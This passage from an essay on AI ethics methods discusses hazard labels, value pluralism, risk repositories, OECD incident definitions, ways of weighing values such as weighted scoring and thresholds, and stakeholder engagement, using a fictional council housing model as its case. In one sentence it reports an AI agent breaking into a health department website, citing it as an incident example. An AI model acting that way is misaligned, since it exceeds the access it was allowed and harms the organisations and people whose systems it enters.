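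In the typical workshop described in the Data Hazards Project's *Workshop Structure*, a researcher presents a project for five minutes and answers factual questions. Audience members each choose the labels they think apply, discuss the project for twenty minutes while the researcher listens silently, and then choose again. Finally, the researcher tells them which comments resonated most and least. If the borough's planning team brought its housing model, the audience would probably pick "Automates Decision Making" and "Lack of Community Involvement", and the team would have to hear the reasons before defending itself. The organisers aim to prompt thought rather than reach yes-or-no decisions, so they would not tell the team whether to go ahead.

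The evidence that the labels work is thin. In *Using Data Hazards to support safe and ethical digital footprint research*, Di Cara, Zelenka and colleagues asked 15 volunteers, from doctoral students to professors, to discuss predicting mental health from Twitter posts. The volunteers mainly raised a lack of community involvement, the reinforcement of bias, privacy, and misuse. They also thought of the people who have to read and label posts about suicide with little support, a group that a discussion of users' privacy could easily overlook. These concerns are sensible, but the study didn't give a comparable group a list of values to see whether it would raise the same ones, or test whether researchers changed their projects afterwards. The Turing Way's *How to use the Data Hazards project* adds that the labels chosen in workshops are not recorded or shared, which makes them hard for others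 to check.

A doctoral student's experience suggests that people can agree on a label without agreeing on what it means, just as they can with a value. *Data Hazards* reports that visitors to a 2023 conference put stickers on a poster about computer models of proteins in the brain, and five chose "Danger of Misuse". The student took misuse to include painful animal experiments that other scientists might base on the models' predictions, but many biologists would call those experiments an ordinary use.

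### The case for starting with wrongs

The political theorist Judith Shklar gave the classic argument for putting evils first. In a 1989 essay, she wrote that liberalism can begin with a greatest evil that everyone knows and would avoid if they could, which is cruelty and the fear it inspires, without needing a highest good for everyone to pursue. Nobody needs a theory of dignity to see what is wrong with torture. Similarly, someone whose benefits stop without explanation may be certain that something is wrong before knowing whether to call it unfair, opaque or careless.

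The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare real options without agreeing on an ideal. Being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Campaigners against slavery did not need to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like. The borough's officials could agree that it is worse to approve a site without telling the neighbours than to tell them, even if they would never agree on what makes a planning system just. The philosopher A. John Simmons has objected that a series of local improvements can lead away from a much better arrangement that was within reach. Sen's argument also supports a wider comparison than a hazard list provides, because comparing two options includes counting what is good about each.

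Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked with the American commission on research ethics, whose members agreed about particular experiments but differed over the reasons. That experience led them to defend casuistry, or reasoning from cases, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). A casuist starts with a case that almost everyone judges the same way and asks how closely a new one resembles it. Casuistry had a bad name because Blaise Pascal had mocked seventeenth-century Jesuits for using it to excuse nearly anything, but judges reason from precedents in much the same way.

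AI now has its own precedents, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A council considering buying a fraud classifier could ask whether the system would also single out a minority, and whether officials would stop payments before checking the facts.

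But the council also has to choose the precedent. One official may compare the classifier with the Dutch scandal, and another with ordinary tax audits, which few consider unjust even though inspectors also select people by risk. To decide which comparison is closer, they must say which features of a case matter morally, so they are discussing values again.

Leslie and colleagues add that bioethics and human rights both grew out of atrocities. This shows that concrete wrongs can move people to act when abstract ideals have not, but it is weaker evidence that wrongs are easy to recognise. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years. A panel of mostly medical experts reviewed it in 1969 and let it continue, and it ended in 1972, after a journalist told the public. Shklar herself warned in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that people with power tend to see injustices done to others as misfortunes,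 so she wanted to hear from the victims. If she was right, a planning team that draws up its list of hazards alone will miss some that residents would find obvious.

### Whether a hazard presupposes a value

Calling a feature hazardous implies that it could cause harm, and identifying a harm requires some view about which interests or rights matter. So a team that starts with hazards seems to have started with values without mentioning them. For example, the Data Hazards Project's *Data Hazard labels* describes ranking people as a hazard "in its own right", and reinforcing bias too, even if nobody uses the result to harm anyone directly. An official who thinks ranking applicants by need is the fairest way to allocate council flats would want to know what is hazardous about it.

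Algorithmic nudging is a harder case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008 for a way of presenting choices that steers people without removing any option or changing the costs much. Suppose a council's program predicts which tenants will soon fall behind with their rent and sends each of them a reminder, timed and worded to make payment most likely. Arrears and evictions fall, and few tenants know how the program chose the message. An official who cares most about wellbeing will consider the service a success, while one who cares most about self-determination will consider it manipulative. They could agree on every fact, so further research on arrears would not settle the matter. Leslie and colleagues have already sided with the second official when they write that nudging can treat people as "malleable objects of prediction".

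Values can also hide a hazard. A team that thinks of privacy as purely individual may stop looking once each person has consented, and miss the claims of families and communities that some of Oguine and colleagues' experts described. A similar problem arose with the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona. Members gave blood to university researchers for work on diabetes and later learned that others had used it to study schizophrenia and the origins of their people. The university settled the dispute in 2010. Many of the objections were about individual consent, but the research on origins also contradicted the tribe's traditional account of where it came from, and any injury from that would be to the group. Leslie's 2019 description of privacy mentions the individual's consent and life plans, so a team that relied on it could overlook such a case.

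A different problem is whether people are harmed when they miss out on benefits because nobody builds a system. If the borough rejects the housing model, some families may spend extra years in temporary accommodation. The council has not made them worse off than they were before, but it may have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and philosophers disagree about which comparison defines harm. Many also hold that failing to help someone differs from harming them.

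A list of AI hazards settles this question without argument, because a system that nobody builds has no hazards. Similarly, under Perset and Aranda's definition, an AI incident occurs only when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, so leaving families in hostels would not count as one, however many families were affected. Starting from hazards therefore favours doing nothing, unless the team also lists the problems with its current procedure. Leslie and colleagues partly correct for this in their stakeholder impact assessment, a documented review that covers possible benefits as well as harms. However, their derivation of the four values has no row for benefits that people miss out on.

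The objection succeeds if starting from hazards is supposed to avoid values altogether. It is less effective against the more modest claim that discussion should begin with hazards and turn to values later. People can often recognise a harm before they have named the value behind it, and people with different values can recognise the same harm. When a council leaks its tenants' bank details, those who care about wellbeing, autonomy or property will all object. In the three disputed cases, the values support different conclusions. The method is therefore most reliable where a list of values would have caused little argument anyway.

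Studying hazards teaches people how systems fail, which they cannot learn by reflecting on values. A person could think about justice for years without realising that a medical model may work poorly for some patients because the people who collected its data left them out. Knowing how such failures happen also helps a team prevent them.

### Whether the SUM Values are a list

Leslie and colleagues deny that a fixed or universally accepted list of values could provide "a common starting point", but they then present four values and, a few pages later, call them "this common starting point". The four values come with 19 more specific instructions, from encouraging all voices to be heard to minimising the risk of misuse.

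Leslie and colleagues reply that the values only start a discussion, and that the workbook is a "living document" that will improve with feedback. This resolves the inconsistency but makes their position less distinctive, because few people who publish value lists claim that theirs is final. Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete, and UNESCO's member states left conflicts between their principles to be settled case by case.

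The reply is also hard to reconcile with Leslie's 2019 view that the values should supply "well-defined criteria" for deciding whether a project is ethically permissible. Criteria that can rule out a project do more than start a conversation, and people affected by the decision could reasonably ask why these four values count and others don't. Saying that the values respond to real hazards only partly answers them, since someone had to choose the hazards. The four hazards in the workbook do not include job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies, or the electricity that AI consumes.

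### Whether hazard lists agree more than value lists

If wrongs are easier to recognise than ideals, people who list the dangers of AI should agree more than people who list its values. The best evidence comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere collect existing classifications of AI risks into a public database that they update regularly. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They sorted these into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and unequal performance across groups.

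The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third, with a range from one to 20. Coverage was somewhat higher for value lists. Based on the counts that Jobin and colleagues published, the average guideline mentioned about five of their eleven clusters of values, or nearly half.

That comparison is rough, because finer categories reduce the overlap between any two documents. Agreement looks much better across the seven broad domains, and more than three quarters of the documents discuss the safety and failures of AI systems. Some of the documents cover only language models, so other risks were outside their scope. As with values, an omission is poor evidence of disagreement. The figures do not show that people disagree more about hazards than about values, but they also do not support the idea that hazards are where people agree.

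The same word also covers different things, as it does on value lists. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data in one document and to freedom from government surveillance in another. The documents differ, too, over who is at fault. Of the risks Slattery and colleagues could classify, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both.

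The welfare and rights of AI systems is the rarest subdomain, appearing in 3% of the documents. Whether anyone can harm an AI system depends on whether it has interests, and no one could determine that from a record of past accidents. The database also omits the likelihood and severity of each risk, so a council could use it to check for gaps but not to decide which risks to deal with first.

Governments have come closer to a shared definition. Perset and Aranda developed theirs with national delegations to the OECD, after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

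- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept the definitions of both terms and added 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory.

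This is an achievement, but the governments did not avoid values. The third item refers to human rights directly, so anyone who applies it needs a list of rights. The agreement is also looser on details. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what makes an incident serious, and they note that damage to an election may count as disruption of critical infrastructure in one country and as harm to communities in another. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that, as of April 2026, no working criteria existed for when a country should raise an incident with others.

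The OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor that collects news reports and uses AI to classify them, is the hardest test of the definition. In November 2026 it held about 18,900 incidents and hazards. It classified the Australian airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 office jobs, as it outsourced work and adopted more AI, as an incident because the cuts violated labour rights. It classified an official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years as a hazard, although the official also expected new jobs elsewhere. A trade unionist might accept both labels. An economist might reply that companies routinely cut jobs lawfully, and that calling this a violation of rights requires an argument. The OECD does not treat the labels as its official view, and some may be software mistakes, but two careful human readers could disagree about Qantas for the same reasons as the unionist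 and the economist.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Leslie and colleagues describe their method as "empirically driven" and begin with "real-world" problems. Read strictly, this would limit them to harms that people have already suffered. Rules for medical experiments came too late for the men in the Tuskegee study, and an AI system can affect far more people before anyone notices a fault.

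In practice, researchers don't apply the restriction strictly. Leslie and colleagues include the possible misuse of AI to make bioweapons, and Perset and Aranda define hazards as events that have not yet caused harm. Researchers who classify risks draw on both past incidents and possible future harms, as the additions in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) show. One new classification is based on 499 publicly reported incidents and another on 135 incidents with chatbots, while a third describes how AI could lead to catastrophes such as a sudden loss of human control.

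Past incidents are a poor guide to new kinds of system. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a model can show unexpected abilities after its release, which can cause types of incident nobody had planned for. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of such events, noticed a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. The 2019 and 2023 Turing lists would cover this only under their broad headings for unsafe or hazardous outcomes, so a team that had read either list carefully would have had no particular reason to ask what an agent might do without permission.

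Incident records also depend on what journalists report. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and finds that media attention shifts between them. A theme can therefore decline in the record while the harm continues. The problem is worse for harms that build up slowly. If people gradually lose the habit of talking to council staff because a chatbot answers their questions, there is no single event for a newspaper to report. Loss of connection is probably the hardest of the four Turing hazards to detect with an incident database.

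A team can reason about future harms, but it then loses much of what made wrongs attractive as a starting point. Shklar could appeal to cruelty because people have seen it and its victims can describe it. An accident that has not happened has no witnesses, so the team has to rely on forecasts that experts dispute and on its own judgement of what would be bad. For harms that can be put right, it may be reasonable to wait for some evidence and correct the system quickly. An engineered pandemic would not allow this, and a council or government that waited for an incident before adding it to the list would have misunderstood the list's purpose.

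## Weighing values that conflict

A team can agree on its values and still find that those values support different decisions. Leslie and colleagues offer civil servants an exercise for this situation, based on two well-known families of moral theory.

### Consequences and principles

Consequentialists judge an action by how good its results are. Deontologists judge it by whether it follows a principle that everyone could adopt, even if breaking the principle would lead to better results. Leslie and colleagues suggest placing each side of a conflict under "consequences" or "principles" and then comparing the two, without asking a team to choose one theory permanently.

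"AI Ethics Under Moral Pluralism Without a Fixed List of Values" gives two examples of weighing conflicting values. Someone hiding a murderer's intended victim in the cellar should lie to the murderer, because the consequences matter more than the rule against lying. But someone who could win a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work should not do so, because the rule against deceiving people matters more in that case.

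In the housing case, faster building is a good consequence of using the model. Dropping the talks with neighbours damages Connect, the value that covers human contact and social cohesion. One official could weigh this damage as another consequence and conclude that the extra homes outweigh it, while another could treat respect for social cohesion as a principle that no number of homes can override.

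Sorting the arguments this way can save a team some time. Two officials may spend an hour arguing about how much residents would miss the consultation, when one of them would object to dropping it even if nobody missed it and so would not be persuaded by a survey of residents.

But the exercise does not tell the team which official is right. Leslie and colleagues advise that consequences may matter more when the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks of following a principle, and that principles may matter more when following one is crucial to a cherished right. A team can apply this advice only if it already knows how to weigh the benefits against the principle, which is what it wanted help with. This difficulty is easy to miss in the everyday examples because almost everyone knows the answer before sorting anything.

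A value can also fit under either heading, consequences or principles. Homes are a matter of principle if families have a right to housing, and people can value consultation for its consequences, such as trust in the council. A team that puts homes under consequences and consultation under principles gives consultation a protection that homes lack, and it may not notice that this choice needs a reason.

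In the training workshop, small groups each take a pair of conflicting values, write down what both approaches imply, and draft a plan for balancing them. Everyone then votes on whether to develop the model. Whichever way they vote, in the next exercise the fictional council goes ahead with a changed project, in which officials consult the neighbours about each application after all and try the model in a small area before extending it.

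So the council redesigns the project to give up less of either value. A team should look for such a redesign before weighing the values against each other, but some conflict may remain. Here, consulting the neighbours again takes time, so some families will wait longer for a home.

### Judgement and more precise rules

Ross thought we should resolve such conflicts by studying the case and judging which duty is more pressing. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that one of Ross's duties keeps its force even when another outweighs it. So a council that was right to drop the consultation would still owe the neighbours something, perhaps an explanation or a new garden nearby.

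The American philosopher Henry Richardson objects that judgement of this kind is arbitrary. People can always reach a verdict by weighing duties in their heads, but they cannot show others what justifies it. An official can tell the neighbours how many families need homes and how many gardens will be lost, but not why that many families is enough to justify losing that many gardens.

Some bioethicists have tried to avoid this by ranking their principles in advance. Tristram Engelhardt, for example, put autonomy above beneficence. In a strict ranking, people must satisfy the higher principle completely before they consider the lower one. This makes decisions predictable, but a council that ranked consultation above housing could not cancel a single consultation meeting, no matter how many homes it could build by doing so.

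In 1990 Richardson proposed the alternative that Beauchamp and Childress later adopted, making the principles more precise. He called it specification. A more precise norm specifies a general one if it meets three conditions:

- Anything that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one.
- The new norm adds real content, such as who must do what, when, where or how, and does not just make an exception.
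- The added content is relevant to the old norm.

The borough could do this with both of its principles. "Give residents a say" could become "give residents a say by consulting the neighbours of every green site before listing it". "Provide homes quickly" could become "provide homes quickly by approving the conversion of empty buildings in advance". The council can follow both new norms at once, and officials can use them to decide new applications without weighing housing against consultation again.

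However, a developer could propose "give residents a say by publishing the whole list online for three months", which also meets the conditions. Richardson would choose between such versions by how well each fits the other norms people accept, but developers and neighbours may accept different ones. Furlan adds that somebody has to decide which principle to narrow, which looks much like the weighing that specification was supposed to replace. Furlan also doubts that a norm can both keep the original's content and change it. A resident who lives beside an empty office and gets no say under the borough's new norms might well complain that the council has cut the principle down rather than clarified it.

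Furlan's main objection is that morality cannot be codified. Nobody can describe what all kind acts share in a way that would let someone without the concept of kindness recognise new examples. If other moral concepts are similar, no finite set of rules will cover every combination of facts. That is a good argument against a complete moral code, but a council only needs rules for the kinds of site it actually has, and it can revise them when an unusual case turns up. Even an imperfect rule has an advantage over unaided judgement, because the neighbours can read it and point out its faults.

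### The ethical matrix

Specification does not help much if the team has overlooked an affected group. Ben Mepham, a British bioethicist, introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to prevent this in decisions about food and farming. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a table with a column for each of three principles (wellbeing, autonomy and fairness) and a row for each affected group, which may include animals and wildlife. Users can change both the principles and the groups. A matrix for the Norwegian fishing industry had seven groups, including future generations, and replaced autonomy with dignity.

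A matrix for the borough's original plan might look like this. The entries are illustrative, though several come from example harms that Leslie and colleagues offer workshop trainers.

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless families | They get homes sooner, but outdated data may put some far from shops and services | They have more homes to choose from | The model may pass over deprived areas, as past planners did |
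| Neighbours | They may lose a garden or park | They have no say about the building next door | A few streets may get most of the building |
| Planning officers | They have less paperwork | Their professional judgement counts for less | They may get the blame for the model's mistakes |

Users often score each cell from −2 to +2, but Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores "a serious misuse" of the matrix. The numbers are only shorthand for "quite" and "very", and some cells matter more than others. Harming a group may also matter more than benefiting it by the same amount. And the better of two options may still be much worse than a third that nobody has examined.

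*Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'* (Schroeder and Palmer, 2003) applies the matrix to bovine somatotrophin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield by up to 15%. It also raises their risk of a painful udder inflammation by at least 15 to 45%. According to the European Commission, animal welfare did not seem to have been an issue when the United States decided on the hormone, an omission that is easy to notice in a matrix with a row for cows.

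Schroeder and Palmer concluded that the matrix helps people find relevant facts but not weigh them. Counting the good and bad cells would give a trivial harm the same weight as a grave one. It would also settle the matter on consequentialist grounds, although Mepham had chosen the principles to represent several moral traditions. Ranking the cells would favour one tradition too, and people would never agree on the ranking. Schroeder and Palmer thought the only workable way to decide was for the affected parties to discuss the facts and vote if necessary.

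### Scores and weights

Many public bodies compare options by adding up scores, with each criterion weighted by how much it counts. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, recommends scoring each option on each criterion, multiplying each score by the criterion's weight, and adding up the results. A high score on one criterion can then make up for a low score on another.

This example and its scores are invented. The borough has three options. Under full automation, the council approves whatever sites the model selects. With an AI shortlist, the model suggests sites, and officials consult the neighbours before approving any. With no system, the council keeps its slow procedure. The team scores each option out of 10 for welfare (how well people are housed), connection (contact between residents and the council) and fairness (how evenly the benefits and burdens fall).

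| Option | Welfare | Connection | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| AI shortlist with consultation | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| No system | 2 | 8 | 5 |

*Multi-criteria analysis* warns that the winning option can still be worse than doing nothing, so it makes sense to include the option of having no system. Each of the three options is the best on one criterion, so the team cannot discard any of them without using weights.

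The weights must add up to 1. If welfare has a weight of 0.7 and the other two criteria have 0.15 each, full automation gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 7.35. Three sets of weights produce three different results:

| Weights for welfare, connection and fairness | Full automation | AI shortlist | No system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.33 | 6.33 | 5.00 | AI shortlist |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 7.35 | 6.15 | 3.35 | Full automation |
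| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.00 | 6.80 | 7.10 | No system |

So the team can get any answer it likes by choosing suitable weights. It could easily choose them after seeing the scores, which is a good reason to discuss the weights openly.

People also tend to misunderstand what a weight means. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect their choice. The guide tells analysts to base a criterion's weight on how much the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion matters, a method called swing weighting. In the borough, the fairness scores differ by only one point, so fairness has little effect on the result even if the officials care about it deeply.

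The calculation also assumes that a point on one criterion matters equally whatever the scores on the others. This could easily be false in the borough. Residents may care more about being consulted when the council is building a lot. In that case, a point for connection would be worth more under full automation than under the current procedure.

UK central government is fairly cautious about these methods. Its guide allows trained analysts to use multi-criteria analysis to narrow a long list of options, but not to choose from the final shortlist, where they must compare costs with benefits or effectiveness. The guide rejects plain scoring and weighting, as in the invented example, as lacking transparency and objectivity. *The Green Book* (2026), the latest edition of the rules that the guide supplements, describes appraisal as a source of advice for others, who make the decision.

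### Agreeing on the option but not the weights

The borough's residents and officials may never agree on exact weights, but they might agree on ranges. Suppose they all give welfare a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 and connection a weight between 0.3 and 0.6, with the rest going to fairness. The AI shortlist then wins for every combination of weights within those ranges.

This is easy to check. Let w be the weight for welfare and c the weight for connection, so that fairness has 1 − w − c. Subtracting the other options' totals from the shortlist's gives:

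shortlist − full automation = 1 − 4w + 4c

shortlist − no system = 1 + 3w − 2c

Full automation can win only if the weight for welfare exceeds the weight for connection by more than 0.25. Within the agreed ranges, the difference is at most 0.2, so the shortlist always leads full automation by at least 0.2 points. It also leads having no system by at least 0.4 points, with the smallest lead when w is 0.2 and c is 0.6. A resident who cares mostly about connection and a charity worker who cares mostly about housing can therefore both support the shortlist while still disagreeing about what matters most.

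They do need to agree fairly closely on the scores. If the shortlist scored 6 for connection instead of 7, someone with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would prefer full automation by 6.1 to 6.0. In the UK government guide's worked example, one option's score on a criterion changes from 40 to 80 between two tables without explanation. Moving some weight between the criteria then puts that option first, but with a score of 40 it would have stayed behind the original winner.

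Amartya Sen has argued that people can make good decisions with a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The parties in the borough share one, since they all put the shortlist first but disagree about whether full automation is better than no system. An official who insisted on a complete ranking would have to settle that disagreement, even though it doesn't affect what the council should do.

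A partial ordering is less helpful when no option comes first for everyone. If the group also included people with the more extreme weights in the table, each of the three options would be somebody's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values describes Sen's distinction between optimisation and maximisation. Optimisation requires an option at least as good as every other, and the group could not agree that any option was. Maximisation requires only an option that is not worse than any other. All three would meet this standard, so the council could defend any of them but would need another basis for choosing.

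The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different standard, which allows an option only if it is best on at least one relevant consideration. If the team ignored fairness, the shortlist would come second on both welfare and connection, so Levi's standard would exclude it while Sen's would allow it. That is an awkward result for Levi, because a reasonable compromise is often second-best on everything.

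Sen's standard would also let a council with no ranking between full automation and no system buy the model, abandon it a year later, and then buy a slightly worse one. Each switch would be permissible on its own, but the council would end up with a worse model than the one it abandoned. It can prevent this by keeping a record of its decisions and refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

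### Whether weights assume a common measure

Pluralists who deny that values have a common measure will object that weights supply one. If welfare has a weight of 0.5 and connection 0.25, one point of welfare is worth two points of connection, which sets an exchange rate between homes and human contact. Using a range of weights makes the rate less exact but does not remove it.

Joseph Raz's work suggests why some people would find the calculation itself offensive. People are usually indignant when offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being someone's companion. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than money. A resident could similarly feel that the council had stopped treating people as neighbours once it calculated how many homes their opinions were worth.

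In defence of scoring, *Multi-criteria analysis* points out that nearly all decisions imply some weights, even if nobody states them. Residents can at least dispute weights that the council has written down. But a single decision implies very little about the weights behind it, because the council could choose the same shortlist with any weights in a wide range, or without thinking about weights at all. The council also does not have to apply the same rate next time. The pluralist's objection therefore succeeds against a team that believes it has measured how much each value is worth, but it is weaker against a team that uses the numbers to find out whether its disagreements affect the decision.

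Scoring still misrepresents people who think consultation is a duty. Even if a council gave connection a weight of 0.9, a large enough gain in housing could outweigh a small loss of consultation. These people want some options ruled out, rather than a higher weight.

### Minimum standards

A threshold is a minimum standard that no benefit elsewhere can override. If the team requires every option to score at least 5 for connection, it can rule out full automation, which scores 2, without assigning weights. Even someone who gives welfare a weight of 0.7 must then choose between the other two options, and will prefer the shortlist by 6.15 to 3.35.

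Official guidance on appraisal already uses minimum standards. Analysts rate options red, amber or green against a project's critical success factors and discard the red ones before any scoring. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts that people may not want to trade one criterion against another "where ethical issues are central", but warns that methods without trade-offs are often poor at distinguishing between the remaining options.

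Setting a minimum for connection is different from ranking it above welfare. The philosopher James Griffin uses the word "trumping" for cases in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. If connection trumped welfare, the council would have to reject the shortlist and leave families in hostels, because having no system scores 8 for connection and the shortlist scores 7. With a minimum of 5, the council can still accept a lower connection score, down to 5, to get families into homes.

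The parties can settle some cases by setting several minimums, without deciding how much of one value to trade for another. If a homelessness charity also demanded at least 5 for welfare, the council would have to drop its current procedure, leaving only the shortlist. But if the charity demanded 7, no option would meet both minimums, and the parties would have to lower one or find a better plan.

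The choice of 5 is also somewhat arbitrary, and a team that sets the minimum after seeing the scores can use it to exclude an option it dislikes. A minimum stated in words and agreed on beforehand would be better, such as "the council will not approve a building without asking the neighbours". The parties can then argue about whether to keep that promise whatever the consequences, which is easier than arguing about a number.

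French researchers developed a family of methods, called outranking, that combines weights with a kind of minimum. One option outranks another if it does better on enough important criteria and is not much worse on any. Some pairs may remain unranked, as in Sen's partial orderings. In the borough, full automation could not outrank the shortlist if the team counted scoring five points lower on connection as "much worse". *Multi-criteria analysis* calls the cut-offs rather arbitrary but says the approach reflects political reality, because an option that does very badly in one respect tends to provoke strong opposition.

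### Machines that reason across moral theories

Some researchers want AI systems to do this weighing themselves. Several earlier systems contained more than one moral theory but picked only one for each decision. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects that such a system is no longer pluralist when it acts.

Newer designs combine the theories. Yaacov describes a 2024 system by Dognin and colleagues that produces a short recommendation from each of several moral viewpoints and merges them, using weights learned from similar situations. A 2025 system by Dubey and colleagues scores every possible action from five moral perspectives and adds up the scores. It then chooses the action that best completes its task with the highest combined score. This is close to the borough's weighted scoring, with moral theories in place of values.

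One of Yaacov's two main criticisms of these designs is that people who think hard about a dilemma often change their view of what it is about, and then the weights they started with no longer apply. For example, a care robot whose confused patient is fighting off essential treatment might weigh his safety against his autonomy. But if he turned out to be frightened only of the bright lights, the sensible response would be to turn them down. A system with fixed weights could score every option correctly and still treat the problem as a conflict between safety and autonomy.

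The other criticism applies to Dubey and colleagues, whose system uses moral scores to decide how to carry out its task but not whether to carry it out. Yaacov imagines a system that has to launch a weather balloon when every possible site would require destroying a village's only source of clean water. Not launching the balloon may be the right decision, but the system doesn't score that option.

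Yaacov proposes a system built from large language models. It would first learn a universal moral threshold from philosophical texts and from cases in which a respectable theory leads to an indefensible result, such as killing one patient to give five others his organs. Each community could then set its own priorities within that threshold. A society with little crime might put privacy before security, for example, but no society could deny undocumented immigrants basic rights.

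When values conflict, the system would first look for a solution that satisfies everyone. For example, if one patient wants a breeze but an open window would make the patient in the next bed cold, a robot nurse could provide a quiet fan. If no such solution exists, the system would try a compromise, or compensation for whoever loses out. It would weigh the reasons for each option only if those failed, and it might still owe the losing side an apology. Because this process takes time, Yaacov suggests using the slow system's decisions to train a faster one for emergencies.

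This order also makes sense for human teams, and the fictional council followed part of it when it redesigned the housing project. But Yaacov has published only a plan for the system, and does not explain how it would determine when to stop deliberating or what it should do when the reasons are closely balanced. The system would also still use learned weights at the end. These would be easier to revise than the weights in the designs Yaacov criticises, but a pluralist who rejects exchange rates between values would object to both for much the same reason.

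The threshold also depends on a disputed moral judgment. Yaacov holds that it is outside the bounds of morality to refuse to sacrifice one person to save a million, so the system should exclude that refusal. Some deontologists would defend it, and the system would reject their argument before deliberating. Yaacov also leaves open whether the system should learn its weights from experts, the public or both.

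## Deliberation inside an AI project

Yaacov wants machines to deliberate about conflicting values, whereas Leslie and colleagues assign this deliberation to the project team and, where the stakes are high enough, to the people its system will affect. Their procedure has two parts. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team works out whom the project may affect and how to involve them. In the stakeholder impact assessment, it answers a long list of questions about likely harms and benefits before building the system, before launching it, and at intervals while it runs.

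### Deciding whom to ask

The team does the first round within the organisation, before talking to any outsiders. It uses planning documents and desk research to describe the system, its purpose and its data. It lists the people with a stake in the project, checking for the nine characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as age, disability and race, and for other circumstances that could make someone vulnerable. It notes how the project might support or damage each of the SUM Values for each group, and decides which groups to put first. The team records all this in a Project Summary Report, which it revises after every later assessment.

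Leslie and colleagues supply eleven fictional people to practise on in the housing case. Hayley lives in an overcrowded flat with her husband and three children. Faster building could get her a bigger home, but the model might select sites far from her son's specialist school. Ali, who is 17, helps to run a community garden that the model could mark as suitable for housing. Terry rents a room and worries that new mixed-income housing will push up rents until he has to leave.

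The notes for workshop trainers suggest an odd answer for Nick, an electrician in emergency accommodation who wants a home where he feels safe. They list "None" under potential benefits to him, even though the council wants the model because people like Nick need homes. A team can evidently follow the procedure and still overlook an obvious interest, which is a good reason to ask people like Nick about their interests.

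Next, the team examines its own "positionality", social scientists' term for how people's background, education, income and place in an organisation affect what they notice. Participants draw a hot-air balloon, with the team's strengths as hot air and its limitations as sandbags, and list the viewpoints the team lacks. Two of the three fictional team members live in other boroughs. The third, Michael, proposed the project partly because he wants a career in AI. None of them is waiting for a council home, so the team has to get that viewpoint from outside. It might also want to hear from someone with less to gain from the project than Michael.

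The team then chooses how much say to give its stakeholders in the impact assessment:

- **Inform:** the team publishes its assessments.
- **Consult:** it invites comments and considers them.
- **Partner:** it carries out the assessments with stakeholders and shares the decision about whether the project is justifiable.
- **Empower:** stakeholders carry out their own assessment and make that decision.

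The team should give participants more say when the project is riskier or the team's own experience has bigger gaps. It picks a method only after setting this objective. A newsletter can inform people and a survey can consult them, but a partnership needs something like a focus group or a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 residents deliberate for two to seven days. The team also has to consider its budget and whether participants need childcare, transport or payment. If it can't afford as much involvement as the risks warrant, it should record how it weighed the risks against its budget.

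Leslie and colleagues ask for an explicit objective because they worry that engagement can be "cosmetic". A written objective makes it easier to catch a team that promised a partnership but only ran a survey. It is less useful against a team that chose "consult" from the start because that was cheaper. In the housing case, the council removes the temptation to choose the cheaper option by insisting on a partnership even if the team recommended less.

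### Three rounds of questions

The template for the impact assessment has spaces for the date, the team members and any outsiders they consulted. Leslie and colleagues begin it by asking whether AI is the right solution, given the existing procedure, the available data and what users need. Later questions cover effects on individuals, such as their privacy and ability to decide freely, and effects on society, including discrimination, social cohesion and people's right to take part in public affairs. The team adds questions specific to its field. Where appropriate, it puts the questions to stakeholders too.

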